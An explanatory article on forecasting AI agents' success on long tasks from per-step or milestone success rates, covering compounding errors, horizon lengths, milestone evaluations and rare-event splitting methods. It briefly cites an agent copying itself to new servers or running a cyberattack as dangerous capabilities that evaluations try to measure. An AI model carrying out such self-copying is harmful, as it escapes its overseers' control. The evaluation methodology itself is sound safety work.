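# Forecasting Whether an AI Agent Will Complete a Long Task from Its Success on Single Steps

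## Why long tasks are estimated from their steps

An AI agent is a language model combined with software, called scaffolding, that repeatedly prompts the model, carries out its commands on a computer and returns the results. Agents write programs, look things up and run experiments, and a single task can take hours or days. Evaluators want to know how often an agent will finish such a task. When complete successes are common, they can run the agent and count them. When successes are rare, they use a formula to estimate the chance from smaller pieces of evidence, most often the agent's success on single steps. Reliability engineers have long made similar estimates for machines. Under Lusser's law, if a machine needs all of its parts and the parts fail independently, the probability that it works is the product of the parts' reliabilities. For example, a machine with two parts whose reliabilities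 are 0.95 and 0.8 has a reliability of 0.76.

A step can be any part into which an evaluator divides a task, from a single command to a subtask of many hours. A milestone is a step whose end state someone can check, such as a file that exists or a server that responds. Not every long job counts as a long task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the evaluation group METR publishes its measurements, treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split them up. METR's typical multi-hour task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what came before.

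Evaluators want to know the end-to-end success rate, which is the share of complete runs, started from the beginning, in which the agent achieves the task's goal. This rate is specific to one agent on one task, and an average over many tasks can hide large differences between them. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR's GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so an average near one half would describe few of those tasks.

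### The cost of counting

The direct way to estimate an agent's success rate on a long task is to run the agent N times and take the share of successes. This estimate is unbiased, and its variance is P(1 − P)/N, where P is the true success rate. When P is small, however, the method requires many runs. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) shows that the expected number of runs needed to see one success is 1/P. For a success rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 10,000 complete runs. Even that many runs leave a 37% chance of seeing no success, since (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 is about 0.37. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true rate would take about a million runs.

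Trying a short question 10,000 times is affordable. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), which deals with single prompts, checks its forecasts against 10,000 samples per problem. Long agent runs cost far more. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code, a single run of one of the largest tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. In a cheaper run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251. At these prices, 10,000 runs of one agent on one task would cost about $26 million for the larger task and $2.5 million for gotree.

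Evaluators usually run each task only a few times. Epoch AI runs each task on its MirrorCode leaderboard three times. METR runs each of its tasks six times, about 1,000 runs in all, which typically takes at least one to two weeks. Samples of this size suit agents that succeed fairly often, but they are too small to measure rare success. With 95% confidence, six failures in six runs rule out only success rates above about 39%, and three failures in three runs only those above about 63%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes a task's true success probability from its observed pass rate, since two tasks with the same true probability can show different pass rates after a limited number of attempts. If an agent has no recorded success on a task, the task may be impossible for it, or the agent may complete it one time in ten.

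Højmark and colleagues observe that even a low probability of success may be unacceptable for tasks with severe consequences. A success rate of 1 in 10,000 doesn't matter when choosing a coding assistant, but it may matter when assessing whether an agent could carry out a cyberattack or copy itself to new servers. An agent may also get many chances to succeed.

### The chain rule

Suppose that an agent can complete a task only by passing every one of n milestones in order, and that the last milestone is the goal itself. Write M1 for the event that a run passes the first milestone, M2 for the second, and so on. Then

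P(task) = P(M1) × P(M2 | M1) × P(M3 | M1 and M2) × … × P(Mn | all earlier milestones)

where the vertical bar means "given". Each factor is a conditional step success: the probability of passing a step given that the run has passed all the earlier ones. The formula is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. It holds however strongly the steps depend on one another, because each factor already takes account of what came before.

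This is what makes splitting a task worthwhile. Ten milestones with a conditional success of 40% each give a task rate of 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000. Nobody needs 10,000 runs to measure a rate of 40%. If the evaluator can start the agent at each milestone, a few dozen short runs there already give a usable figure. Højmark and colleagues show that when the task rate really is the product of the milestone rates, N runs at each milestone give an estimate with a variance no larger than that from N complete runs. The inequality comes down to

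(1/p1 − 1) + (1/p2 − 1) + … + (1/pn − 1) ≤ 1/P − 1

where p1 to pn are the milestone rates and P is their product. With ten milestones at 40%, the left side is 15 and the right side is about 9,500. A hundred runs at each of the ten milestones, which cost roughly as much as a hundred complete runs if the milestones are equally long, give an estimate with a standard error of about 40% of the true value. Complete runs would need to number about 60,000 to do as well.

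The result requires conditional rates, but evaluators often have only marginal ones. A step's marginal success rate is the probability of passing it averaged over all runs, whatever happened earlier. If the steps are independent, the product of marginal rates is correct, because a step's chances don't depend on how earlier steps went. If they aren't independent, the product can be too high or too low. For example, each of four cards dealt from a full deck, considered alone, has a 1 in 13 chance of being an ace, and multiplying the four marginal probabilities gives 1 in 28,561 for four aces. But each ace dealt leaves fewer in the deck, so the correct product is 4/52 × 3/51 × 2/50 × 1/49, or 1 in 270,725. The marginal calculation is more than nine times too high.

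With agents, the error can easily go the other way, and multiplying the marginal success rates of the steps gives too low an estimate. For example, an agent might make 100 runs of a task with two necessary steps, cleaning a dataset and then writing code to analyse it. In 50 runs it cleans the data correctly, and in 40 of those it also writes correct analysis code. In the other 50 runs the data are wrong, but the analysis code is correct in 10. The marginal success rate on each step is 50%, so multiplying them gives 25%, but the true rate is 40%. The chain rule gives the true rate because it multiplies the success rate on the first step by the success rate on the second step among runs where the first succeeded: 0.5 × (40/50) = 0.4.

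An evaluator can also underestimate an agent's chance of completing a task by counting steps it never reached as failures. Suppose the evaluator stops every run in which the cleaning fails and marks the analysis as failed too. The recorded success on analysis drops to 40 in 100, and the product to 20%, because the calculation now counts each cleaning failure twice. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents on security tasks, describes a real case in which failing at a step could be confused with never reaching it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to be poor at reusing a state it had reached earlier in a task, but most of the apparent weakness was a failure to reach that state.

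The simplest calculation gives every step the same success probability p and treats the steps as independent, so a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. The formula is popular because it needs only these two numbers. At 90% per step, a ten-step task succeeds about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which offers the figure only as a baseline. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task agents, similarly treats independent compounding of errors as a useful null model, but notes that experiments have not confirmed it as a law.

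### Three assumptions behind a product estimate

A product estimate multiplies the probabilities of success on each step. It relies on three assumptions, each of which can fail while the other two hold.

One is that every step is necessary. Some tasks fit this well. To obtain a bitcoin address, an agent downloads wallet software, creates a wallet and generates the address, and it is hard to see another order. An agent building a web product, by contrast, might install a software library before or after it signs up for a data service, or find a way to do without the service. In general,

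P(task) = P(all milestones passed in order) + P(goal reached some other way)

and the chain rule covers only the first term. If the second term is not zero, even a perfectly measured product comes out too low. How much too low depends on how many routes the evaluator failed to think of, which is an awkward thing to estimate.

The estimate also depends on using the right conditional rates. The rate for the seventh milestone should describe runs that have passed the first six, in whatever condition they arrive, with untidy files, a long history of commands and perhaps half the budget gone. Evaluators usually measure a more convenient rate, which in the milestone method means starting the agent from a prepared state, set up as if the earlier steps were complete. The guarantees in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of what failed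 milestone tests can establish, require success rates from prepared states to be at least as high as those from the states an agent reaches in use, whatever has happened before. The milestone tests do not check this condition. The estimate can be too high or too low, because a tidy prepared state may make the next step easier than in a real run, while an unfamiliar one may make it harder. Step outcomes may also share a common cause that separate tests miss.

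The remaining assumption behind p^n is that an error is final, so one wrong step fails the task. Real agents sometimes notice a mistake and repair it, and then p^n underestimates their chance of success. How much repairs distort the estimate depends on how the evaluator defines passing a step. If a step counts as passed whenever the agent eventually completes it, p already includes repairs made within the step, but if p is the chance that a single command is correct on the first try, it includes no repairs. Even the first definition leaves out repairs made after the step has ended, as when an agent fails a milestone, moves on, discovers the problem two milestones later and goes back to fix it.

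Together, these assumptions can change a forecast substantially. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of dependent requests to software services. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed the separate segments 94.9% of the time on average, which predicts a success rate of about 35% over 20 segments. The observed rate was 72.7%. Part of the gap probably comes from grading, since an agent can pass a long chain without passing every intermediate check applied to the separate segments.

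### Evidence and forecasts

Evaluators also use evidence other than success on steps. When an agent cannot get past a step at all, they may measure the help it needs. An expert chooses among continuations that the model proposes, and the evaluator converts the amount of choosing into an implied probability of success without help. Another approach is to measure how success falls as tasks get longer. METR records how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures, and uses it to find the time horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50% or some other chosen level. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time could explain the results on one suite of research-engineering tasks. Ord took this as a sign that longer tasks involve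 more subtasks, where failing any one means failing the task.

The forecasts differ as well. The most modest is for one run by an agent that exists today, which the chain rule gives. A second is for a campaign, a series of attempts at the same task that needs only one success. If each attempt is a fresh, independent run with success probability P, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − P)^k. For P = 1 in 10,000, that is about 10% after 1,000 attempts and 63% after 10,000. So a success rate that is negligible for one run may not be negligible for an operator with a large budget. The formula leaves out anything the agent keeps from one attempt to the next. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the risk from a campaign depends heavily on how much progress a failed attempt erases.

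The most ambitious forecasts are for models that do not exist yet. Step tests on today's agent help with these only if the forecaster also estimates how much the step success rates will rise. Because the rates are multiplied together, a small error in that estimate grows with each step. Evidence from task length is more useful here because it already shows a trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, found that the 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days across models released between 2019 and early 2025. Extending that trend means assuming that the pace continues, and it also requires tasks long enough to test the newest agents. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

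## How small changes in step success become large changes in task success

The formula p^n, turned round, gives the number of steps an agent can complete before its chance of success falls to a chosen level s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this number, H, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

rounded up to a whole step. They call H the horizon length. It is a count of steps, whereas METR's time horizon is an amount of human working time. The formula rests on the same assumptions as p^n: constant, independent step success and no self-correction. Sinha and colleagues use the formula for intuition, and their own experiments show p changing as a task goes on.

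At a success level of 50%, ln(s) is about −0.69. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is about −(1 − p), where 1 − p is the step error rate. The horizon length, ln(s)/ln(p), is then about 0.69 divided by the step error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon.

| Step success | Steps at which task success falls below 50% | Success on 50 steps | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.5% | almost 0 |
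| 95% | 14 | 8% | almost 0 |
| 98% | 35 | 36% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 69 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 139 | 78% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 95% | 61% |

For the horizon to double five times, from one step to 32, step success has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98%. Each gain is smaller than the last, so scores on a single-step benchmark would seem to level off while the length of task the agent could complete kept doubling.

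### One percentage point over 50 steps

A small relative change in p produces a relative change in the task success rate P that is about n times as large:

ΔP / P ≈ n × Δp / p

On a task of 50 steps, raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 is a relative gain of about 1.02%, so the rule gives a relative gain in task success of about 51%. The exact gain is 66%, from 0.36 to 0.61, because the rule is accurate only for very small changes. On a task of 500 steps, the same improvement in p raises the success rate from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 150, and raising p again to 0.999 brings it to 0.61. A modestly better model can therefore routinely complete tasks that evaluators never saw its predecessor complete.

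A small error in measuring p also becomes a large error in the task forecast. If the true value is 0.98 and the measured value is 0.99, the forecast for a 50-step task is 61%, but the agent will succeed only 36% of the time. Errors of this size are hard to avoid. If an agent passes 98 of 100 tests of a step, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 93.0% to 99.8%. If all 50 steps share that rate, task success could be anywhere from 3% to 89%. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the task estimate would take about 5,100 step tests. About 175 complete runs, or 8,700 steps, would give the same precision, so testing single steps saves few steps when complete successes are this common.

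Measurement errors also do more damage when they all point the same way. Suppose the evaluator tests each of the 50 steps separately and each estimate is off by about one percentage point at random. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel and the product will typically be off by about 7%. But if a lenient grader makes every estimate one point too high, the product is 66% too high.

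A forecast is most sensitive to the step error rate when the expected number of errors in a run is about one. That number is n times the step error rate, and when the rate is small, P is close to e raised to the power of minus that number. With one expected error, P is 37%. Halving the expected number raises P to 61%, and doubling it lowers P to 14%. With 0.05 expected errors, P is 95%, and doubling them only lowers it to 90%. With ten expected errors, P is about 1 in 22,000, and with five it is about 1 in 150. Both look like zero on a chart, but the difference matters to an evaluator worried about rare successes.

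Developers can use the formula in reverse to set a target error rate for each step. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses systems that check each intermediate result before building on it. To guarantee that the probability of failure over N steps is below δ, the error rate among accepted results must stay below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N). For a 90% chance of completing 50 steps, the limit is about 0.21%. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a system that can repair an error after accepting it may tolerate a higher rate.

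### Forecasting a model that does not exist yet

To forecast a future model's task success, an evaluator can measure the step error rates of several past models, extrapolate the trend to the new model's release date, and use the result to calculate the product of the step success probabilities. This makes a forecast possible even if every past model scored zero on the whole task. Extrapolating the error rate is better than extrapolating the step success probability p, because an error rate can keep halving, while a rising straight line fitted to p would eventually exceed 1.

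For example, suppose today's step error rate is 2% and the task has 500 steps. If the past models are few, the evaluator may know only that the error rate falls by a factor of somewhere between 1.5 and 3 each year. The forecasts for task success are then:

| | Error rate falls 1.5-fold a year | Twofold | Threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| After two years | 1.2% | 8% | 33% |
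| After three years | 5% | 29% | 69% |

The highest and lowest forecasts of the step error rate differ by a factor of two after one year and a factor of eight after three. The horizon lengths differ by the same factors. On a 50-step task, the three-year forecasts of success would range only from 74% to 96%, because success would be close to 100%. Neither range includes the uncertainty in today's 2% step error rate or the chance that the trend changes.

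This kind of composition has worked on a task whose designers kept the step error rate steady. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They measured the error rate on a random sample of moves and used it to choose how much error correction the full task would need. Their system, MAKER, asks a language model for each move several times and accepts an answer once it leads every other by k votes. If a single response is correct with probability p, and the votes are independent with only one wrong alternative, the accepted move is correct with probability

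1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For p = 0.99, requiring a lead of three votes gives an error rate of about 1 in a million per move and a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to about 99%. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. Each call received only the information needed for one move, so later moves were not made harder by a long history.

Most agents work with a growing history, and multiplying step success rates may not predict success on long tasks even if it does on short ones. In *APIFlow-Bench*, with results pooled across agents, the product of the segment pass rates was within 0.1 percentage points of the observed success rate on chains of two segments. On chains of 20, the observed rate was 33 points higher than the product.

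### Smooth gains that look sudden

An earlier debate about language models involved the same formula. In 2022, researchers used the term "emergent abilities" for skills that seemed absent in smaller models and abruptly present in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that much of the abruptness came from the scoring. Suppose an answer consists of five tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model produces one at a time, and only a completely correct answer counts. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 30% to 60% to 90%, the score rises from 0.2% to 8% to 59%. The weakest model would probably get none of 100 questions right. But the average number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 3.5 to 2 to 0.5.

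Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of exact answers, the sudden jumps became smooth improvements. Adding test questions while keeping the exact-answer score showed that even the small models performed above chance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities previously reported in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that token errors are not independent, but the formula still reproduced the general shape of the curves.

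Later work found sharp jumps that the choice of score does not explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied continuous scores to two sets of multiple-choice exam questions and still found a tipping point when the model's error in predicting its training text fell below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks with sharp jumps under partial-credit scoring, including French–English translation.

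Smooth measures can still be informative. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a comparison of 31 models in which the models' error in predicting text had a correlation of about −0.95 with their scores on twelve benchmarks. Forecasters therefore have good reason to track step error rates, but they cannot assume that these rates will always fall smoothly.

### Measured horizon lengths

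Sinha and colleagues designed a task to test how long a model can keep carrying out easy steps. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning. A run counts as a success at a given turn only if the model has made no mistake up to that point.

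Researchers ran open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 families 100 times each on a task that required keeping a running total. Each turn gave the model one word, and the model had to look up the word's number and add it to the total without written reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task success within 15 turns. Under the horizon formula, that corresponds to a constant step success of at most about 95.5%. An evaluator who tested only the first turn and recorded 99% would have forecast that task success would stay above 50% for about 69 turns. The models became less accurate as the runs went on, partly because their own earlier errors made new ones more likely. Testing the parts of a step separately would also have misled the evaluator, since the models were nearly perfect at either looking up numbers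 or adding pairs of numbers, but had more trouble doing both while keeping track of a total.

Models that reason in writing before they answer did far better. Sinha and colleagues gave these models all the words in one turn and searched for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432, xAI's Grok 4 384 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If step success were constant, GPT-5's would be about 99.99% and Gemini's 99.81%. An eighteenfold difference in horizon would then come from a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step, which an ordinary test of single steps would miss. The measured horizons are rough because cost limited the frontier models to between 20 and 50 runs, which gives a standard error of six to nine percentage points at 80% success.

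In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 dependent tool calls. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, about 14% of runs would succeed. Of the 34 runs on one provider's servers that produced an answer, 21 (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs produced no answer, although some were development runs that the researchers stopped. Counting all 71 as failures lowers the success rate to 20%. A 62% success rate implies a step success of 99.75%, and a 20% rate implies 99.2%, so a difference of about half a percentage point per step changes task success by 42 points.

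A falling success curve does not show whether the step error rate is constant. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) therefore measured errors at each step of a 400-step record-keeping task, using Qwen3-8B. The model had to process each new record and recognise any it had seen before. Among runs with no earlier recognition error, the rate of such errors rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to about 1.1% in the second. At the first-half rate, a run would have a 47% chance of completing 400 steps without a recognition error, but the two measured rates together give about 7%. Part of the rise came from the task's design, because records repeated after 150 or 300 steps could only appear late in a run.

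Newer models also do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code scored about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI, so a step error rate measured with one scaffold may not apply to the same model with another.

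## Measuring each step from a prepared starting point

An agent that fails early in most full runs rarely reaches the later steps, so those runs give little evidence of how it would do on them. The milestone method solves this by starting the agent at each step in turn. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), as a fallback for tasks that an agent had never completed in a full run.

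The evaluator chooses milestones that every successful run must pass in a fixed order, then prepares a starting state for each one, as if the agent had just passed the milestone before it. Phuong and colleagues built these states from a golden solution, which is a correct solution written by a person, and ran the agent ten times from each. The share of runs that reach the next milestone estimates the conditional step success, and the product of these shares estimates the end-to-end success rate. If no run reaches a given milestone, the product is zero. In such cases, Phuong and colleagues measured how much expert help the agent needed.

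Ten runs per milestone leave a lot of uncertainty, which Phuong and colleagues expressed with a Bayesian interval. Before any runs, the calculation gives equal weight to every possible success rate from 0 to 1 for each milestone. After s passes in N runs, the rate has a Beta(s + 1, N − s + 1) distribution, whose mean is (s + 1)/(N + 2). To get an interval for the whole task, an evaluator can draw one value from each milestone's distribution, multiply the values, and repeat many thousands of times.

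For example, an agent might pass four milestones in 9, 7, 5 and 8 of ten runs. Multiplying these shares gives 25%, but the Bayesian calculation gives a mean of 21%, with about 95% of the simulated products between 7% and 40%. The mean is lower because the calculation starts by giving equal weight to every possible pass rate. This has the same effect as adding one pass and one failure to each milestone's results, which pulls high rates down and low rates up. With the same shares from 100 runs per milestone, the difference would be only half a percentage point.

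Phuong and colleagues reported the upper end of such an interval, which here would be 40%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that such a bound does not limit how often the method would be wrong for an agent with a given true rate. The interval also accounts only for chance variation between runs. If the milestones are badly chosen or the prepared states differ from those the agent reaches by itself, the true rate can lie outside the interval no matter how many runs the evaluator does.

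### Gains in precision

Suppose a task has two milestones, each with a success rate of 1 in 20, so the end-to-end rate is 1 in 400. If an evaluator makes 100 complete runs, about 95 will fail at the first milestone and give no information about the second. There is a 78% chance that none of the 100 succeeds, which would make the estimate zero. A single success would make it 1%, four times the true rate. With the milestone method, the evaluator makes 100 runs at the first milestone and another 100 from a state just after it. Each set should contain about five passes, and the chance that either contains none is about 1%.

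If the two sets of runs are independent, the variance of the product is

(p² + p(1 − p)/N)² − p⁴

where p is the success rate at each milestone and N is the number of runs at each. With p = 0.05 and N = 100, this comes to 0.0000026. The variance from 100 complete runs is 0.0000249, about 9.6 times as large, and ten million simulated evaluations gave a ratio of 9.5. The standard error falls from 0.50 percentage points to 0.16, on a true rate of 0.25%. The formula that Højmark and colleagues use in their proof leaves out a small term and would give a ratio of 10.5, but their conclusion, that milestones never increase the variance, also holds for the exact formula.

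This comparison assumes that 100 runs of the full task use about the same resources as 200 runs of half the length. This holds if a failed run continues until it uses up its budget. But if the evaluator can stop a run as soon as it fails the first milestone, the 100 full-task runs use only about half the resources of the milestone tests. The variance ratio for equal resources is then about 5.

Each additional milestone helps less than the one before. The table below assumes a fixed end-to-end success rate of 1 in 400, equally hard milestones, and 100 runs at each.

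| Milestones | Success at each | Standard error as a share of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (complete runs) | 0.25% | 200% |
| 2 | 5% | 65% |
| 4 | 22% | 38% |
| 8 | 47% | 30% |
| 16 | 69% | 27% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few milestones. For each extra milestone, the evaluator has to prepare another state, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues leave this work out of their calculations. Each one also adds another point at which a successful run can depart from the evaluator's plan.

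### Older methods for rare events

Scientists and engineers estimated the probabilities of rare events in stages long before anyone tested AI agents. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues trace the idea to 1951 work on particle transmission. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) illustrates it with coin flips. A long run of heads is rare, but heads on the first flip is common, and so is each further head once the earlier ones have come up. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole run.

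Multilevel splitting applies the same idea to a simulation that develops over time. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes a version for communication networks. The researcher defines a score for how close the network is to the rare event, sets several thresholds on that score, and starts many simulations. The program saves the complete state of each simulation that reaches the first threshold. It starts the next batch from those saved states, counts how many reach the second threshold, and repeats this for each later threshold. Multiplying the shares of simulations that reach each threshold gives an estimate of the event's probability. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues explain in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* that restarting promising simulations puts more of the computing effort into informative ones.

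The milestone method is almost the same as splitting if each test starts from a state that the agent reached in an earlier run. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, proved that the splitting estimate is unbiased if the restarted simulations draw their states from exactly the right conditional distribution. For an agent, that is the distribution of states it would be in after passing the earlier milestones by itself. The proof does not cover starting from a golden solution, because that is a single state chosen by a person.

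Højmark and colleagues compare the milestone method most closely with subset simulation, which engineers developed to estimate how often structures fail. According to *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016), subset simulation goes back to the older splitting technique. Unlike the milestone method, it finds new starting states by making random changes to the states that passed a threshold and keeping a changed state only if it also passes. This gives the next stage more varied starting points. Making such changes would be hard with an agent, because an edited transcript might be one that the agent would never produce.

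Another refinement, adaptive splitting, sets the thresholds during the simulation. As *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes it, the program usually keeps a fixed share of the simulations at each stage, those that have advanced furthest, and sets the next threshold accordingly. This prevents any stage from being too hard to measure. But it requires a numerical score for each simulation's progress, and many agent tasks have no obvious score between one milestone and the next.

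Højmark and colleagues recommended that evaluators draw more on these methods. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, have since used adaptive splitting to estimate how often small language models produce particular tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They split on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output, instead of on text. Their starting states come from an approximation fitted to real activations, so a poor fit biases the estimate. They studied single outputs, and an agent that acts over many steps would be harder to study.

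### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tried the method on ten small tasks, some adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, to see how well milestone estimates match measured success. They chose tasks in which each part depends on the result of the one before, which should suit the method. The agents had to work in a terminal, run Python code, and solve logic and maths problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted six tasks, and its older GPT-3.5 attempted the other four.

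The researchers made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 separate attempts at each milestone. A complete run could last at most 30 messages, and the prompt told the agent to submit its intermediate results at certain points. Each attempt at a later milestone continued the saved transcript of a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone, and could use only the messages that run had left.

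They then graded the complete runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct value for every milestone, in order, and the correct final answer. This rule enforces the method's assumptions. Under final-answer grading, only the last submission mattered.

| Task | Number of milestones | Milestone estimate | Upper end of interval | Measured, strict | Measured, final answer |
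|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 2 | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
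| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Double then double | 8 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

Under strict grading, only the agent-script task had a measured rate outside its interval. When only the final answer counted, seven tasks did, all with rates above their intervals. The rates for marathon pace and the Collatz sequence were less than two percentage points above, which is smaller than the standard error of about four points for a rate measured from 100 runs. The larger misses are harder to explain by chance. On freon volume, a task about quantities of a refrigerant under different conditions, the estimate was 56%, but the agent gave the correct answer 91% of the time.

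The researchers graded the same complete runs twice, once strictly, requiring every milestone in order, and once on the final answer alone, so the table also shows where the shortfall came from. On freon volume, 58 of the 100 runs met the strict standard, and another 33 reached the correct answer some other way. Even a perfect measurement of the milestones would have excluded those 33. Across the ten tasks, the milestone estimate averaged 44%, the strict success rate 46%, and the final-answer success rate 58%. Successes outside the prescribed sequence therefore account for about 12 of the 14 points by which the milestone method fell short.

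The shortfall might be larger in ordinary use, because even in the complete runs the prompt told the agents to submit each milestone, which probably kept some of them on the expected path. The experiment also provides little evidence about rare successes, which Phuong and colleagues designed the method to estimate. Nine of the ten tasks had final-answer success rates of at least 25%, high enough to measure directly. Success was rare only on the agent-script task, which was also the only task whose estimate failed under strict grading.

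### Successes that milestones leave out

An agent can complete a task by doing the steps in a different order from the one the evaluator prescribed. An agent solving a crossword, for example, has no reason to follow the order in which the evaluator lists the clues. Or suppose a program has three unrelated bugs, and an agent always fixes all three but is equally likely to fix them in any order. If the evaluator requires a particular order, the agent will fix the right bug first in a third of runs, and in half of those it will also fix the right one second. The milestone estimate is then 1 in 6, although the agent always succeeds.

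The evaluator could avoid this by defining the milestones as "at least one bug fixed", "at least two fixed" and "all three fixed". Every successful run passes these in order, whichever bug the agent fixes first. The evaluator would also have to vary which bugs are already fixed in the prepared states, because a program with the first bug fixed may be easier or harder to finish than one with the second bug fixed.

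Agents can also skip some milestones. In one of the ten tasks, a subtask had 12 possible answers, so an agent that got the earlier parts wrong could still guess correctly 1 time in 12. When an agent is weak, these guesses can make up a large part of its successes. If an agent passes the earlier parts in only 2% of runs, always succeeds in those runs, and guesses in the rest, it will be right about 10% of the time.

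Agents also find routes that the evaluator did not foresee. The researchers expected an agent to solve one maths problem using kilometres per hour, but it worked in marathons per hour. Open-ended tasks allow far more freedom. An agent building a website for hexagonal chess can choose among many web frameworks and ways of coding the rules. A golden solution fixes these choices, so the later tests measure only how well the agent can continue from them. Phuong and colleagues had trouble defining milestones for a task involving a computer worm controlled by a language model, because the right steps depended on how that model behaved.

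Finally, the agent may pass a milestone without the grader detecting it. It may forget to submit an intermediate result or submit it in the wrong format. It may also work something out without writing it down, and in the ten-task experiment models sometimes guessed the output of a long program without running it. Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, found a related problem when they compared agents' actions with a reference solution on tasks that could be done in more than one order. In 65 cases they checked, an action that differed from the reference was legal and moved the task forward.

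All of these causes make the milestone estimate too low, so in a test for dangerous abilities the agent will look safer than it is.

The method works best when each milestone produces something the next one needs. The Bitcoin wallet task from Phuong and colleagues fits this description well, and the evaluator can easily check each result. On such a task, a milestone estimate should be more precise than one from the same number of complete runs, with little bias from alternative routes. The fit still depends on the agent. A public algorithm derives Bitcoin addresses from private keys, so a capable programmer could write code to generate an address without downloading wallet software.

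### Golden solutions and the agent's own states

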